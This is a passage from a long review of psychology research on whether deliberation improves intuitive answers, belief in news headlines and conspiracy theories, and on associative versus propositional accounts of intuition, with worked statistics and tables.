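Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) gave people statistical problems and told one group to reflect and another to give the first answer that came to mind. The group told to reflect got 62 per cent right and the other group got 52 per cent, a difference De Neys cites. People who received neither instruction got 59 per cent right, so asking for the first answer lowered accuracy more than asking for reflection raised it. The study restricted deliberation only mildly, since it didn't enforce a deadline or add a memory task.

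One reason is that people can't apply a rule they don't know. In the group without special instructions, people who had earlier solved two easy problems involving the relevant rule got 69 per cent of the harder problems right, while those who had solved neither got 27 per cent right.

### How often second thoughts help

The two-response design shows how often deliberation changes a wrong answer to a right one, or a right answer to a wrong one. Franiatte and colleagues gave 147 French speakers three kinds of trick question: the one about adults and children in a park, one that set a stereotype against the sizes of two groups, and one about conjunctions. In the last kind, a man named Kadin has studied astronomy and likes science fiction, and people tend to think he is more likely to be a longshoreman and a stargazer than to be a longshoreman. That is impossible, because everyone who is both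 is a longshoreman.

The table shows results from before any training. Its figures are approximate and are derived from the published accuracy of first and final answers and the share of questions people got wrong both times.

| First answer | Final answer | Share of trick questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 47% |
| Right | Right | 29% |
| Wrong | Right | 18% |
| Right | Wrong | 6% |

People ended up with the right answer 47 per cent of the time, and about six in ten of those answers had been right from the start. When people deliberated, they corrected roughly a quarter of their wrong first answers and abandoned about a sixth of their right ones. Deliberation helped overall, but people usually kept their first answer.

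Some of the right first answers could have been guesses, particularly on the questions with two options. But people got about 90 per cent of the control problems right at the first attempt, so they were not guessing most of the time. Nearly two thirds had seen the bat-and-ball problem before, but leaving these people out did not change the conclusions.

De Neys reports that in many studies of logical, moral and cooperative choices, people who ended with the answer that supposedly requires deliberation had usually given it immediately. He accepts that deliberation sometimes corrects an error, but regards this as the exception.

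Evidence from thinking aloud is more mixed. Ball and Richardson (2025), in *Metareasoning*, describe a study by Szaszi and others in which most people who solved Cognitive Reflection Test problems began with the correct answer. But Byrd and others found that most correct answers to a verbal version involved reflection, and most tempting wrong ones did not. One of the verbal problems asks what you would light first if you entered a dark room with a single match and found an oil lamp, a newspaper and wood. (The answer is the match.)

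The two-response design shows whether people can find the answer when they have little chance to deliberate, while thinking aloud shows whether they deliberate when they are free to. Someone who can answer at once may still prefer to check. The problems also differ, since people who have practised arithmetic have an advantage on the numerical ones, whereas few people have practised riddles about matches.

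### Whether logical intuitions are logical

Handley, Ghasemi and Bialek objected that quick correct answers might come from surface features. If so, people should respond to a feature such as a strikingly large number even when it is irrelevant.

Ferreira and colleagues tested this in four experiments, which Ball and Richardson review. In the standard problem, psychologists interview 995 lawyers and 5 engineers, and the description of one interviewee, Dan, fits an engineer. The experimenters added information that made these numbers irrelevant. For example, the psychologists might have picked two lawyers and two engineers on the first day and drawn Dan from those four. Without the description, the chance that he is an engineer would then be one half, however many lawyers there were originally.

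People reacted to the irrelevant numbers in the altered problem much as they did to the relevant numbers in the standard one. Their response times and confidence showed signs of conflict in both, although nothing in the altered problem opposed the stereotype. Many who correctly answered the standard problem also relied on the numbers in the altered one, where they shouldn't have.

These results count against the idea that signs of conflict always reveal an intuitive grasp of probability. They are consistent with a simpler habit of favouring the larger group. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the results to deliberation, suggesting that people learn a rule superficially and keep applying it where it doesn't belong. They did not test this by restricting deliberation, so either explanation is possible.

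Surface features don't fully explain why people accept more valid arguments than invalid ones. In the first two experiments by Evans and colleagues, the word "some" applied to the same group in the premises and the conclusion of every valid argument, but never in an invalid one. People could have accepted valid arguments just because of this match. The third experiment included arguments without this clue, and people still accepted 53 per cent of valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions and only 9 per cent of invalid ones. They had unlimited time, though, so the result shows that they were sensitive to logic but not that this sensitivity was intuitive.

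A habit learned through practice probably falls somewhere between the two. Someone who has done enough exercises with fractions responds to features that normally matter, so they are usually right for a good reason. They go wrong when the same features appear in a problem where those features are irrelevant. The results on irrelevant numbers suggest that many people's statistical intuitions are of this kind.

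### Training the first answer

If practice can turn a calculation into an intuition, teaching people the right method should improve their first answers as well as their considered ones. Franiatte and colleagues tested this by giving 70 of their participants three more problems of each kind, with a short explanation after each. In one problem, a banana and an apple cost $1.40 together and the banana costs $1 more than the apple. The explanation showed, without algebra, that the tempting answer of 40 cents for the apple would make the total $1.80, while 20 cents gives the right total. The other 77 people solved the same problems without explanations.

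| Trick questions answered correctly | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First answers, trained | 37.8% | 82.8% |
| First answers, untrained | 32.8% | 39.2% |
| Final answers, trained | 51.5% | 84.2% |
| Final answers, untrained | 42.8% | 44.2% |

The trained group's first answers improved by 39 percentage points more than the other group's, or about 1.5 times the standard deviation between people before training. For final answers, the difference was 31 points, or about 1.2 standard deviations. After training, people no longer needed deliberation to correct their first answers, because these were nearly as good as their final ones. An earlier study with English speakers found gains of similar size.

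The explanation itself seems to matter. Franiatte and colleagues cite research in which telling people they were wrong, or giving them many similar problems to solve, made little difference on average. People often seem to sense that something is wrong with their answer without knowing how to find a better one.

Trained people still did well on the control problems, where the tempting answer is right, so they had not simply learned to distrust whatever came to mind. But they might have learned shortcuts. Someone who always chose the larger group would be right on both the trick and control versions of the stereotype problems. Always choosing a single description over a combined one would work just as well for Kadin. After training, people could correctly justify only 62 per cent of the right answers they were asked about. Researchers could test whether they had learned the principle by giving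 them problems like Ferreira's, in which the group sizes are irrelevant.

The French study did not test how long the improvement lasted. In earlier studies, people were still more accurate two months after training than they had been before it, and repeating the training within a week made the effect last longer. People could apply what they had learned to new problems of the same kinds, but the researchers did not test whether the training helped with medical diagnosis, hiring or other everyday judgments. Over 90 per cent of the participants had a university degree, which may have made them easier to teach.

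Even so, the results undermine the idea that some answers inherently require deliberation. A person who can at first reach an answer only by working through an explanation may reach it by intuition, within seconds, less than an hour later. A tendency to answer correctly at once may therefore result from earlier deliberation. Mistakes can become automatic in the same way if a person practises a rule they only half understand.

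## Whether more thinking makes beliefs more accurate

Readers have to judge a news headline against what they already know, unlike a logic puzzle, which contains everything they need to solve it. They may also want the headline to be true. Psychologists have two opposing accounts of how deliberation affects judgments about headlines.

*Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) describes a classical account in which people believe false news mainly because they don't stop to think. On this account, deliberation should reduce belief in false headlines without affecting belief in true ones, whichever party the headlines favour. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues instead that when claims are politically charged, people deliberate to protect their political identity, using their reasoning skills to find fault with unwelcome claims and defend welcome ones. If he is right, deliberation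 should make people believe more of the headlines that suit their party and fewer of those that don't, whether or not the headlines are true.

### Reflection scores and political headlines

The earliest evidence was correlational. If Kahan is right, people who score high on the Cognitive Reflection Test should be especially likely to believe false news that favours their own side.

Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond “fake news”*, tested this with 1,973 Americans. They recruited one sample through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and the other through Lucid, a survey service that matches its samples to the national population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. About half of the participants judged whether each of 30 political headlines described a real event in an accurate and unbiased way. The table shows how reflection scores correlated with the tendency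 to say yes. A headline counts as "own side" if it favoured the party of whichever candidate the participant preferred as president, Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump.

| | False, own side | False, other side | True, own side | True, other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred Clinton (Mechanical Turk) | −0.36 | −0.32 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Preferred Trump (Mechanical Turk) | −0.35 | −0.50 | 0.22 | −0.21 |
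| Preferred Clinton (Lucid) | −0.21 | −0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Preferred Trump (Lucid) | −0.11 | −0.23 | 0.06 | −0.07 |

More reflective people were less likely to believe false headlines that favoured their own side, although the correlation was not significant among Trump supporters on Lucid. Ross and colleagues also included hyperpartisan headlines, which report real events in a slanted way. These should be a better test of Kahan's view, since readers can justify believing a slanted headline more easily than an invented one. Yet more reflective people were no more likely to accept hyperpartisan headlines that favoured their own side, and among Trump supporters, the more reflective were less likely to accept them.

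One correlation in the table does fit Kahan's account. Among Trump supporters on Mechanical Turk, more reflective people were less likely to believe true headlines that favoured Democrats. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that some Republicans may be reasoning in a partisan way, but they had not planned to look for a difference between parties, and the correlation was much weaker in the Lucid sample.

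### Discrimination and response bias

A person can reject more false headlines by getting better at recognising them or by doubting everything. Signal detection theory, which researchers also use to study belief bias, separates the two. Let H be the rate at which a person calls true claims true, and F the rate at which they call false claims true. Discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) are then

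d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z again converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who can't tell true from false has a d′ of 0. A positive c means that the person leans towards answering "false", and a negative c that they lean towards "true".

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgments about headlines. People were right about 68.5 per cent of the true headlines and 67.2 per cent of the false ones. H is therefore 0.685 and F is 1 − 0.672 = 0.328, which gives

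d′ = 0.48 − (−0.45) = 0.93
c = −½ × (0.48 − 0.45) ≈ −0.02

On average, people could tell true headlines from false ones moderately well and had almost no bias either way. A statistical model that allows for differences between people and between headlines gives a higher estimate of discrimination, 1.19, but still almost no bias. The distinction between discrimination and bias matters in practice. Sultan and colleagues cite research on a programme that seemed to teach people to spot misinformation but had only made them more inclined to call any news false.

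Of the demographic and psychological factors in the meta-analysis, reflection scores had the largest effect on discrimination (0.66, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.52 to 0.81). Reflective people also leaned slightly towards answering "false". Formal education made no clear difference to discrimination, so reflection scores do not simply measure schooling.

The meta-analysis also gives Kahan some support. People were more inclined to call a headline true if it suited their politics (an effect of 0.29 on response bias), and this inclination was somewhat stronger in people with higher reflection scores (by 0.16, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.24), although they were also better at telling true headlines from false ones. Sultan and colleagues urge caution about the link between reflection and partisan bias because it is small and some large studies have not found it.

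### Conspiracy theories and religion

People who score higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test are also less inclined to believe conspiracy theories. In *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook had about 2,000 people rate official and conspiratorial explanations of events such as the death of Princess Diana. In both of their studies, people with higher scores distinguished more sharply between the two kinds.

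The link with religion is weaker and varies more between countries. A 2016 meta-analysis by Pennycook and others combined 31 studies of about 15,000 people and found a correlation of −0.18 between reflection scores and religious belief. In 2018, Will Gervais and others looked for the same link among 3,461 people in 13 countries. They found it in the pooled data, but it was robust in only three individual countries. About 270 people should usually be enough to detect a correlation of −0.18, so small samples are unlikely to be the whole explanation for this inconsistency. If reflection by itself weakened religious belief, the link should be more consistent across countries.

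Correlations can't show whether deliberation changes what people believe, so researchers have tried prompting people to think analytically. In 2012 Gervais and Ara Norenzayan reported that such prompts lowered religious belief. In one experiment, students who looked at a picture of Rodin's *The Thinker* reported less belief in God than students who looked at a statue of a discus thrower. The sample was small. In 2017 Sanchez and colleagues repeated the experiment with a far larger sample and found no effect. A project that repeated prominent social-science experiments also failed to reproduce the result in 2018.

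These failures undermine the original finding, but they don't show that deliberation leaves religious belief unchanged, because looking at a sculpture may not make anyone deliberate. Another prompt from the 2012 research, a hard-to-read font, did not help people solve reasoning problems.

In 2014, Swami and others found that similar prompts reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Bago and colleagues point out that participants may have guessed what the experimenters wanted, because a prompt to be rational suggests that conspiracy theories are the wrong answer. The experiment also included no true explanations, so the prompts could have made people more sceptical of everything.

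### The numeracy experiments

Kahan's best-known evidence comes from a task in which people interpret a table of numbers. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example with invented data.

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with gun control (75 per cent) and in 107 of the 128 cities without it (84 per cent), so on these figures the cities with gun control did better. Proportions are the right comparison because the table covers many more cities with gun control than without. Someone who compares only 223 with 107 will instead conclude that gun control increases crime.

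In an experiment published in 2017, Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic presented numbers either as results about gun control or as results from a trial of a skin cream, and varied which conclusion the numbers supported. People who were good with numbers did better than others on the skin-cream version. On the gun-control version, their performance depended more than other people's on whether the correct answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues called this pattern motivated numeracy. It could arise if people accept the answer that seems right at first when they like it and look for a flaw when they don't, but only numerate people can find the flaw.

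Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to reproduce the result on five contentious issues with a large random sample of Americans. People were again more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, even after the researchers took their prior beliefs into account. But numerate people did better whether or not the answer suited them, and their advantage was no greater when it did. The partisan bias seems real, but the best sample so far does not support the claim that skill with numbers makes it worse.

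*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* mentions a preregistered replication that also failed to find the pattern. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, people evaluated two fictitious studies. More numerate people judged the two more even-handedly overall, but the data were inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how much people favoured the study that matched their attitude.

### Headlines with and without time to think

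To isolate the effect of deliberation, researchers have to restrict it. Bago and colleagues recruited 1,012 Americans through Mechanical Turk and showed each of them 16 real headlines from social media. Half of the headlines were true, and half favoured Democrats and half Republicans. About 600 people judged the accuracy of each headline twice. For their first answer, they had seven seconds and had to remember a pattern of five dots. The other 400 or so answered only once and took as long as they liked.

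People believed fewer false headlines after deliberating, but about as many true ones as before. The published coefficients imply that deliberation cut the odds of calling a false headline accurate by about a third and barely changed the odds for a true one. In an earlier test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, deliberation also helped people tell true from false.

People also believed headlines that suited their party more than headlines that didn't. The estimated effect of deliberation on this gap was almost exactly zero, and the confidence interval rules out a change of more than about a fifth in the odds. Kahan's account, by contrast, predicts that deliberation widens the gap.

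People in a pilot study took an average of seven seconds to read a headline, so some slower readers may not have finished before they had to answer. That would have made their first answers worse for reasons that have little to do with deliberation. But unfinished reading would not easily explain why the errors were mostly about false headlines.

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, used a time limit without a memory task. They assigned 760 Americans, balanced between the two parties, to judge 32 headlines with either six seconds for each or no limit. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent with the limit and 72.7 per cent without it.

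Sultan and colleagues estimated discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) directly. Rearranging the formulas gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c, which convert their estimates back into the answers of a typical person judging unfamiliar headlines.

| | d′ | c | True headlines called true | False headlines called true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 1.44 | 0.39 | 63% | 13% |
| Six-second limit | 1.17 | 0.34 | 60% | 18% |

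Time pressure made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but it had no clear effect on response bias. People leaned towards answering "false" with or without time pressure. Hurrying led to more mistakes about both true and false headlines, whereas in the experiment by Bago and colleagues, deliberation changed beliefs only about false ones.

By these formulas, if deliberation lowers F and leaves H unchanged, d′ rises by as much as z(F) falls, and c rises by half that amount. People become both better at discriminating and more sceptical. Converting the coefficients of Bago and colleagues to the same scale gives approximate figures for both experiments.

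| Effect of deliberation | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|
| Bago and colleagues | +0.21 | +0.12 |
| Sultan and colleagues | +0.27 | +0.05 |

Both experiments found that deliberation modestly improves discrimination between true and false claims. Their results differ on whether it also makes people more sceptical, but the difference may be due to chance, because Sultan and colleagues' credible interval for the change in bias (−0.02 to 0.13) just includes the other experiment's figure.

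The difference in design could also matter, because Bago and colleagues' main result compares each person's first and second answers, while Sultan and colleagues compared separate groups. When Bago and colleagues compared the hurried first answers with those of the separate group that answered only once, hurry also made people less likely to believe true headlines that favoured the other party, which is closer to what Sultan and colleagues found.

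Time pressure did not change partisan bias in Sultan and colleagues' experiment either. Among people with no time limit, those with higher reflection scores showed slightly more partisan bias, while under time pressure there was no clear link. Kahan's account predicts this pattern, since it implies that partisan reasoning needs time, but the difference between the two conditions could easily have arisen by chance. An earlier analysis of headline judgments by Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, using the same method, found no link between reflection scores and partisan bias.

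A memory task alone seems to make less difference. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026) had 634 people at Chilean universities judge headlines about COVID-19, half of them while remembering a five-digit number. Discrimination between true and false headlines was 2.76 with the number in mind and 2.78 without it, and response bias also hardly changed.

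This result is only weak evidence that deliberation doesn't matter. The headlines were so easy that people believed only about 9 per cent of the false ones, leaving little room for deliberation to help. People also had no deadline, and they took longer to answer when they had a number to remember (8.7 seconds against 8.0). The extra time may have made up for the distraction.

### Arguments about the climate

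Headlines from fact-checking sites are often blatantly false, so most people already know enough to reject them if they stop to think. *Reasoning about climate change* tested harder material, using arguments for and against human-caused climate change that cited real scientific studies. Its two experiments, with 1,007 and 1,266 Americans, also measured people's prior beliefs about climate change, which earlier research on Kahan's account had mostly left out. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to believe that humans are changing the climate, but the correlation between party and belief was only 0.34 in one experiment and 0.44 in the other. Most Republicans in both experiments also believed that humans are changing the climate.

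This allowed the researchers to test a third account, in which deliberation makes people's judgments fit better with their existing beliefs. If this account is right, Republicans who accept human-caused climate change should become more critical of arguments against it when they deliberate, while Kahan's account predicts that they will become more favourable. In each experiment, one group had 28 seconds to read and rate each argument while remembering a pattern of dots, and the other had no restrictions. The table shows how much higher or lower the unrestricted group rated the arguments against human-caused climate change than the restricted group did, on a scale from 0 to 100.

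| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All believers in climate change | −8.1 | −8.5 |
| All deniers | +13.2 | +10.1 |
| Republican believers | −6.2 | −5.9 |
| Republican deniers | +14.3 | +13.8 |

Deliberation moved Republicans in opposite directions depending on what they already believed. After accounting for these beliefs, the researchers found no evidence that deliberation strengthened the effect of party. The figures for deniers are less certain than those for believers because only about 15 per cent of participants were deniers.

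Deliberation did not detectably change how people rated arguments that humans are changing the climate. The researchers suggest this is because people had already met these arguments and knew what they thought of them. A further survey of 4,733 people supports this explanation. The arguments in favour were more familiar on average, and the less familiar an argument was, the more deliberation strengthened the influence of prior belief on how people rated it (r = −0.64).

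The results don't show why people relied on their beliefs. They may have been rationalising, or honestly trying to evaluate an unfamiliar argument with the only information they had. The researchers prefer the second explanation, partly because people defending a belief should work hardest against the arguments they know best, not new ones. That is only indirect evidence, since someone who has met an argument before may already have a defence and need no time to construct one.

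Relying on prior beliefs can be rational when people don't know how far to trust a source. Suppose a source says that humans are not warming the climate. The source may be a good one, which is right 90 per cent of the time, or a useless one, which is right half the time, and at first both seem equally likely. By Bayes's rule, a person who is 90 per cent sure that humans are warming the climate should then trust the source less:

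P(good source) = 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.34 = 0.09 / 0.34 = 0.26

The denominator, 0.34, is this person's overall probability that the source would say such a thing. The same calculation gives the opposite result for someone who is only 10 per cent sure.

| | Person who is 90% sure | Person who is 10% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the source, before and after | 50% → 26% | 50% → 62% |
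| Belief that humans are warming the climate, before and after | 90% → 79% | 10% → 5% |

Both people become less sure that humans are warming the climate, as they should after hearing evidence against it. But they disagree more than before about whether the source is reliable. An experimenter who asked them only to rate the argument would see their disagreement grow, and might mistake this for partisan reasoning.

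### Conspiracy explanations

If deliberation brings judgments into line with prior beliefs, it should lead people who distrust conspiracy theories to reject them more firmly and people drawn to them to accept them more. Bago and colleagues tested this by first asking people whether they believed, for example, that a small group secretly manipulates world events. Participants then rated official and conspiratorial explanations, either under time pressure and cognitive load or without restrictions.

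The first study, with 1,028 people, used well-known theories, such as the claim that the moon landings were fake. Deliberation had no detectable effect. The explanations were long, and people in the restricted group had 31 to 62 seconds for each, so they may have had time to deliberate anyway. Many had probably also made up their minds about the moon landings long before the study.

The second study, with 1,000 people, used a time limit of about 15 seconds and less familiar theories, such as the claim that environmental terrorists blew up the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. This time deliberation helped. The published coefficients imply that it lowered ratings of conspiratorial explanations by about 0.20 standard deviations but ratings of official ones by only about 0.04. As in Bago and colleagues' experiment on headlines, people who could deliberate became more sceptical mainly of the false claims.

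The results fit neither account well when participants are grouped by their inclination to believe in conspiracies. Deliberation improved judgment in the least and most inclined quarters but made no clear difference for the half in between. The researchers suggest that people without strong opinions may not care enough to use the extra time. This is plausible, but they had not planned to divide people into quarters, and their two questions about conspiracies in general may be a poor measure of what a person knows about an oil rig. The overall benefit is also uncertain. When the researchers compared each person's first and second answers instead of comparing separate groups, deliberation helped in the first study but not in the second.

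Deliberation helped even less with arguments that raised doubts about the official account without offering another, such as the question of why Diana's journey to hospital had taken so long. Bago and colleagues found no overall effect of deliberation on how well people distinguished these arguments from official explanations. Such arguments may be harder to reject by thinking because answering them takes specific knowledge that most people don't have, in this case of how French ambulance crews treated her.

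### When background beliefs are wrong

People who deliberate about a claim can only compare it with what they already believe. This explains much of the difference between the experiments. Most Americans know enough about politics to find an invented headline suspicious, so relying on their beliefs makes their judgments more accurate. Climate deniers who rely on their beliefs to judge claims about climate change become less accurate, even if they reason carefully and in good faith.

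Whether deliberation makes a whole group more accurate therefore depends on how many of its members start out with true beliefs. In the first climate experiment, it lowered believers' agreement with arguments against human-caused climate change by 8.1 points and raised deniers' by 13.2. If s is the share of deniers, the two effects cancel out when

(1 − s) × 8.1 = s × 13.2
s = 8.1 / 21.3 = 0.38

Deliberation lowered agreement with these arguments by about 5 points on average in a group that was 15 per cent deniers. It would have raised average agreement if more than 38 per cent of the group had been deniers, or more than 46 per cent based on the figures from the second experiment.

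Particular beliefs can predict mistakes better than a lack of reflection does. In Puebla and colleagues' Chilean sample, discrimination correlated more strongly with belief in pseudoscience (−0.37) and conspiracy theories (−0.30) than with reflection scores (0.18). A person who trusts pseudoscience may think hard about a false medical headline and find that it fits with other things they have read.

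More time doesn't stop people from relying on familiarity when they judge headlines, and the same is true of repeated statements. In Sultan and colleagues' time-pressure experiment, people were much more inclined to call a headline true if they thought they had seen it before, and this effect was slightly stronger when they had unlimited time.

Partisan bias can also make people doubt true claims, as well as believe false ones. Bago and colleagues found a larger partisan gap for true headlines than for false ones. The John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's mirror image*, a summary of research by Gawronski and others, reports that doubting true claims is the more common effect of bias. Such doubts are hard to overcome by deliberating if a person's other beliefs support them.

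New information can help people judge claims when more thought can't. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people were better at telling true headlines from false ones in experiments that displayed each headline's source. The difference was 0.44, compared with a gain of about 0.27 from removing the time limit in the 2022 experiment. The 0.44 estimate is imprecise (its credible interval runs from 0.15 to 0.74), and it comes mainly from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. But readers who can see that a story comes from an established newspaper have something relevant to think about, provided they are right about which newspapers to trust.

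## Whether intuition works by association or by proposition

People can decide after careful thought that a claim is false and still react as if it were true. Whether an argument can change that reaction may depend on the form intuitions take in the mind. Many psychologists have held that intuitions are associations, or links between ideas. Others think they are propositions, which describe how things are.

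Someone who has seen many advertisements for aspirin may think of headaches whenever they think of aspirin. That association would be the same if aspirin caused headaches, because it doesn't specify how the two are related. The proposition that aspirin relieves headaches does, so unlike the association, it can be true or false. De Houwer, Van Dessel and Moran (2020), in *Attitudes beyond associations*, point out that a proposition also assigns roles. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" connect the same two people, but one may be true and the other false.

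If intuitions are associations, they contain no claim to refute, so argument can change them only indirectly, perhaps by leading people to think of two things, such as aspirin and relief, together often enough to form a new link. If intuitions are propositions, a single sentence might change one by giving someone a reason to reject it. The sentence might also fail, since people can automatically recall a proposition they no longer believe.

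### Believing two answers at once

Sloman (1996), in *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning*, argued that people have an associative system of reasoning and a rule-based one. The associative system relies on similarity and on which things have occurred close together in time. The rule-based system uses symbols and variables, which let people apply the same rule to many subjects.

Sloman's evidence included cases in which people seem to believe two contradictory answers at once. In the best-known case, people read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. Between 80 and 90 per cent say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. That is impossible, for the same reason as with Kadin the stargazing longshoreman. Yet people who accept this may still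 feel their first answer was right. He concluded that each system had produced its own answer.

Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, replied that the wording of the question could explain the conflict. About 30 to 40 per cent of people seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. If Linda has a 5 per cent chance of being a bank teller, and 60 per cent of bank tellers like her are active feminists, she has a 3 per cent chance of being a feminist bank teller and a 2 per cent chance of being one who is not a feminist. On that reading, the popular answer is correct. A person could therefore find both answers convincing because each is correct under a different reading of the question.

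Unstated assumptions can have the same effect. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the game-show host opens another to reveal a goat instead of the prize, then offers a switch. Whether switching helps depends on how the host decides which door to open. Someone who feels torn may be making two different assumptions about the host, and could do so with a single system of reasoning.

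Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation when people understand the question and still feel drawn to the wrong answer. But even then, the conflict doesn't show that the wrong answer came from an association. The thought that a feminist bank teller sounds more like Linda is a true proposition, and two propositions can conflict, just as De Neys's competing intuitions can. People might also switch between the answers without believing both at once.

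Gigerenzer and Regier also objected that the two systems were poorly defined. Some computer models weigh many uncertain clues at once, which Sloman considered typical of association, but they do so by explicitly following the rules of probability. To make the distinction testable, Gigerenzer and Regier suggested counting an inference as associative only if shared features or closeness in time could explain it.

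### How a rejected thought can stay active

Psychologists have tested the two views mainly on likes and dislikes, which are easier to create in a laboratory than intuitions about Linda. People tend to like things they have seen alongside pleasant things and dislike things they have seen alongside unpleasant ones. Some of these reactions are automatic evaluations, which occur quickly and without intention.

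Psychologists often measure automatic evaluations with the Implicit Association Test, in which people use two keys to sort faces and words. If people respond faster when a man's face shares a key with words like "horrible" than when it shares one with words like "wonderful", psychologists infer that their automatic evaluation of him is more negative than their evaluation of the other person in the test.

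Gawronski and Bodenhausen (2018), in *Evaluative Conditioning From the Perspective of the Associative-Propositional Evaluation Model*, describe how automatic evaluations could differ from considered ones. In their model, someone who often comes across jokes about old people driving badly forms a link between old people and bad driving just from encountering the two together, whether or not they think the jokes are fair.

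When this person later sees an elderly driver, the idea of bad driving becomes active and produces a negative reaction. The reaction suggests that old people are bad drivers, and the person accepts this belief by default. They question it only if it is inconsistent with something else they are considering, such as the fact that their elderly neighbour drives well. They can resolve the inconsistency by rejecting one of the beliefs or by looking for information that reconciles them.

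Rejecting the belief that old people are bad drivers changes what a person says about them, but the mental link between old people and bad driving stays active. Thinking "it isn't true that old people are bad drivers" brings both ideas to mind and may even strengthen the link. Thinking "old people are good drivers" is more effective because it creates or activates a link to good driving. In this model, an argument can change an intuition by giving people something new to affirm, but not just by refuting what they thought before.

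Gawronski and Bodenhausen propose that the mind stores both associations and propositions in a single associative network, in which higher levels specify how the ideas at lower levels are related. In *Associating Versus Proposing or Associating What We Propose*, a comment on an earlier version of the model, Albarracín, Hart and McCulloch similarly describe propositions as associations whose order matters. De Houwer and colleagues doubt that existing network models can represent relations flexibly enough, but their main reply is that anything in the mind that specifies how things are related, such as who loves whom, is a proposition, even if it consists of associative links.

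Experiments can test whether seeing two things together creates a mental link between them regardless of how they are related. In 2013 Moran and Bar-Anan showed people cartoon creatures that started or stopped either a pleasant melody or a scream. When asked, people preferred the creatures that stopped the scream to those that stopped the melody. Their automatic evaluations showed the opposite preference, as the model predicts if people had linked each creature with the sound they heard.

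Later results were less favourable to the model. When Moran and others told people to notice whether each creature was doing something good or bad, automatic evaluations also reflected what the creatures did. Bading and others kept the learning stage the same and changed only which creatures the test compared. People then automatically preferred a creature that had started the melody to one that had stopped it. If links alone determined these evaluations, people should have evaluated both creatures equally, because both were linked with the melody.

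Peters and Gawronski tested whether people form links even from claims they know to be false. People read statements about four men, guessed whether each was true, and were then told the answer. Of the statements about each man, 75 per cent were positive for two of the men and negative for the other two. The feedback confirmed the majority of the statements for some of the men and contradicted it for others. The model implied that automatic evaluations would reflect the majority even when the feedback contradicted it, but they reflected the feedback. The feedback influenced automatic evaluations less than considered ones only when it came after a delay. Gawronski and Bodenhausen acknowledge that this result challenges their assumption about learning. Rejecting a claim immediately may prevent an automatic reaction that a later rejection might not remove.

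### The glass walkway

Many visitors who step onto the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon tremble, even though they know the glass will hold them and sincerely say so. The philosopher Tamar Gendler proposed in 2008 that they tremble because of a mental state separate from belief, which she called "alief". Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, describes aliefs as nonconscious states that are more basic than beliefs but, like beliefs, combine with desires to produce behaviour.

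In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne discusses Gendler's argument that people revise their beliefs as soon as their overall evidence changes. If a visitor learned that the glass was cracked, she would stop saying that it was safe. But she keeps trembling however much the staff reassure her, so on this argument the trembling doesn't express a belief.

Marley-Payne replies that the beliefs people profess also often fail to respond to evidence. A mathematics student may read a sound proof several times before believing its conclusion. A teenager may accept career advice from his friends after ignoring the same advice from his parents. Conversely, states that people can't put into words may respond well to evidence. A baseball fielder who can't say where a ball will land can still watch it and run to the right place. These examples show that responsiveness to evidence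 doesn't neatly separate what people say from what they do, but they give less reason to think that the visitor's fear responds to evidence about the glass.

Philosophers have also tried to explain the trembling without adding a new kind of state, and Thompson describes two such proposals. In the first, the visitor believes both that she is safe and that she isn't, which makes her irrational. In the second, her mind contains separate sets of beliefs that guide different behaviour, and each set may be consistent. Thompson thinks ordinary categories, including beliefs people hold without consciously considering them, may be enough. He warns that the reasons for adding alief would also justify adding many other states.

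Perhaps the visitor only partly believes that she is safe. She might talk like someone who believes it but not feel like one, or she might have a slight doubt, which would matter because a fall would kill her. But a slight doubt would not explain why she would feel calmer on an opaque bridge that she thought was no safer.

Habit better explains another of Marley-Payne's cases. Ben knows that roadworks have closed the bridge he normally takes to work, and tells people so, but he still sets off towards it. He may be following a routine without believing that the bridge is open. The visitor to the Grand Canyon, by contrast, probably has no routine for walking on glass.

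Gendler also used alief to explain why people who sincerely support racial equality can automatically associate black faces with bad qualities. In her view, their aliefs are racist but their beliefs are not. Thompson credits the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum with pointing out that if aliefs are not propositions, what makes them racist needs further explanation. A state that is neither true nor false can't misrepresent people, so something else would have to make it racist.

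### Intuitions as propositions

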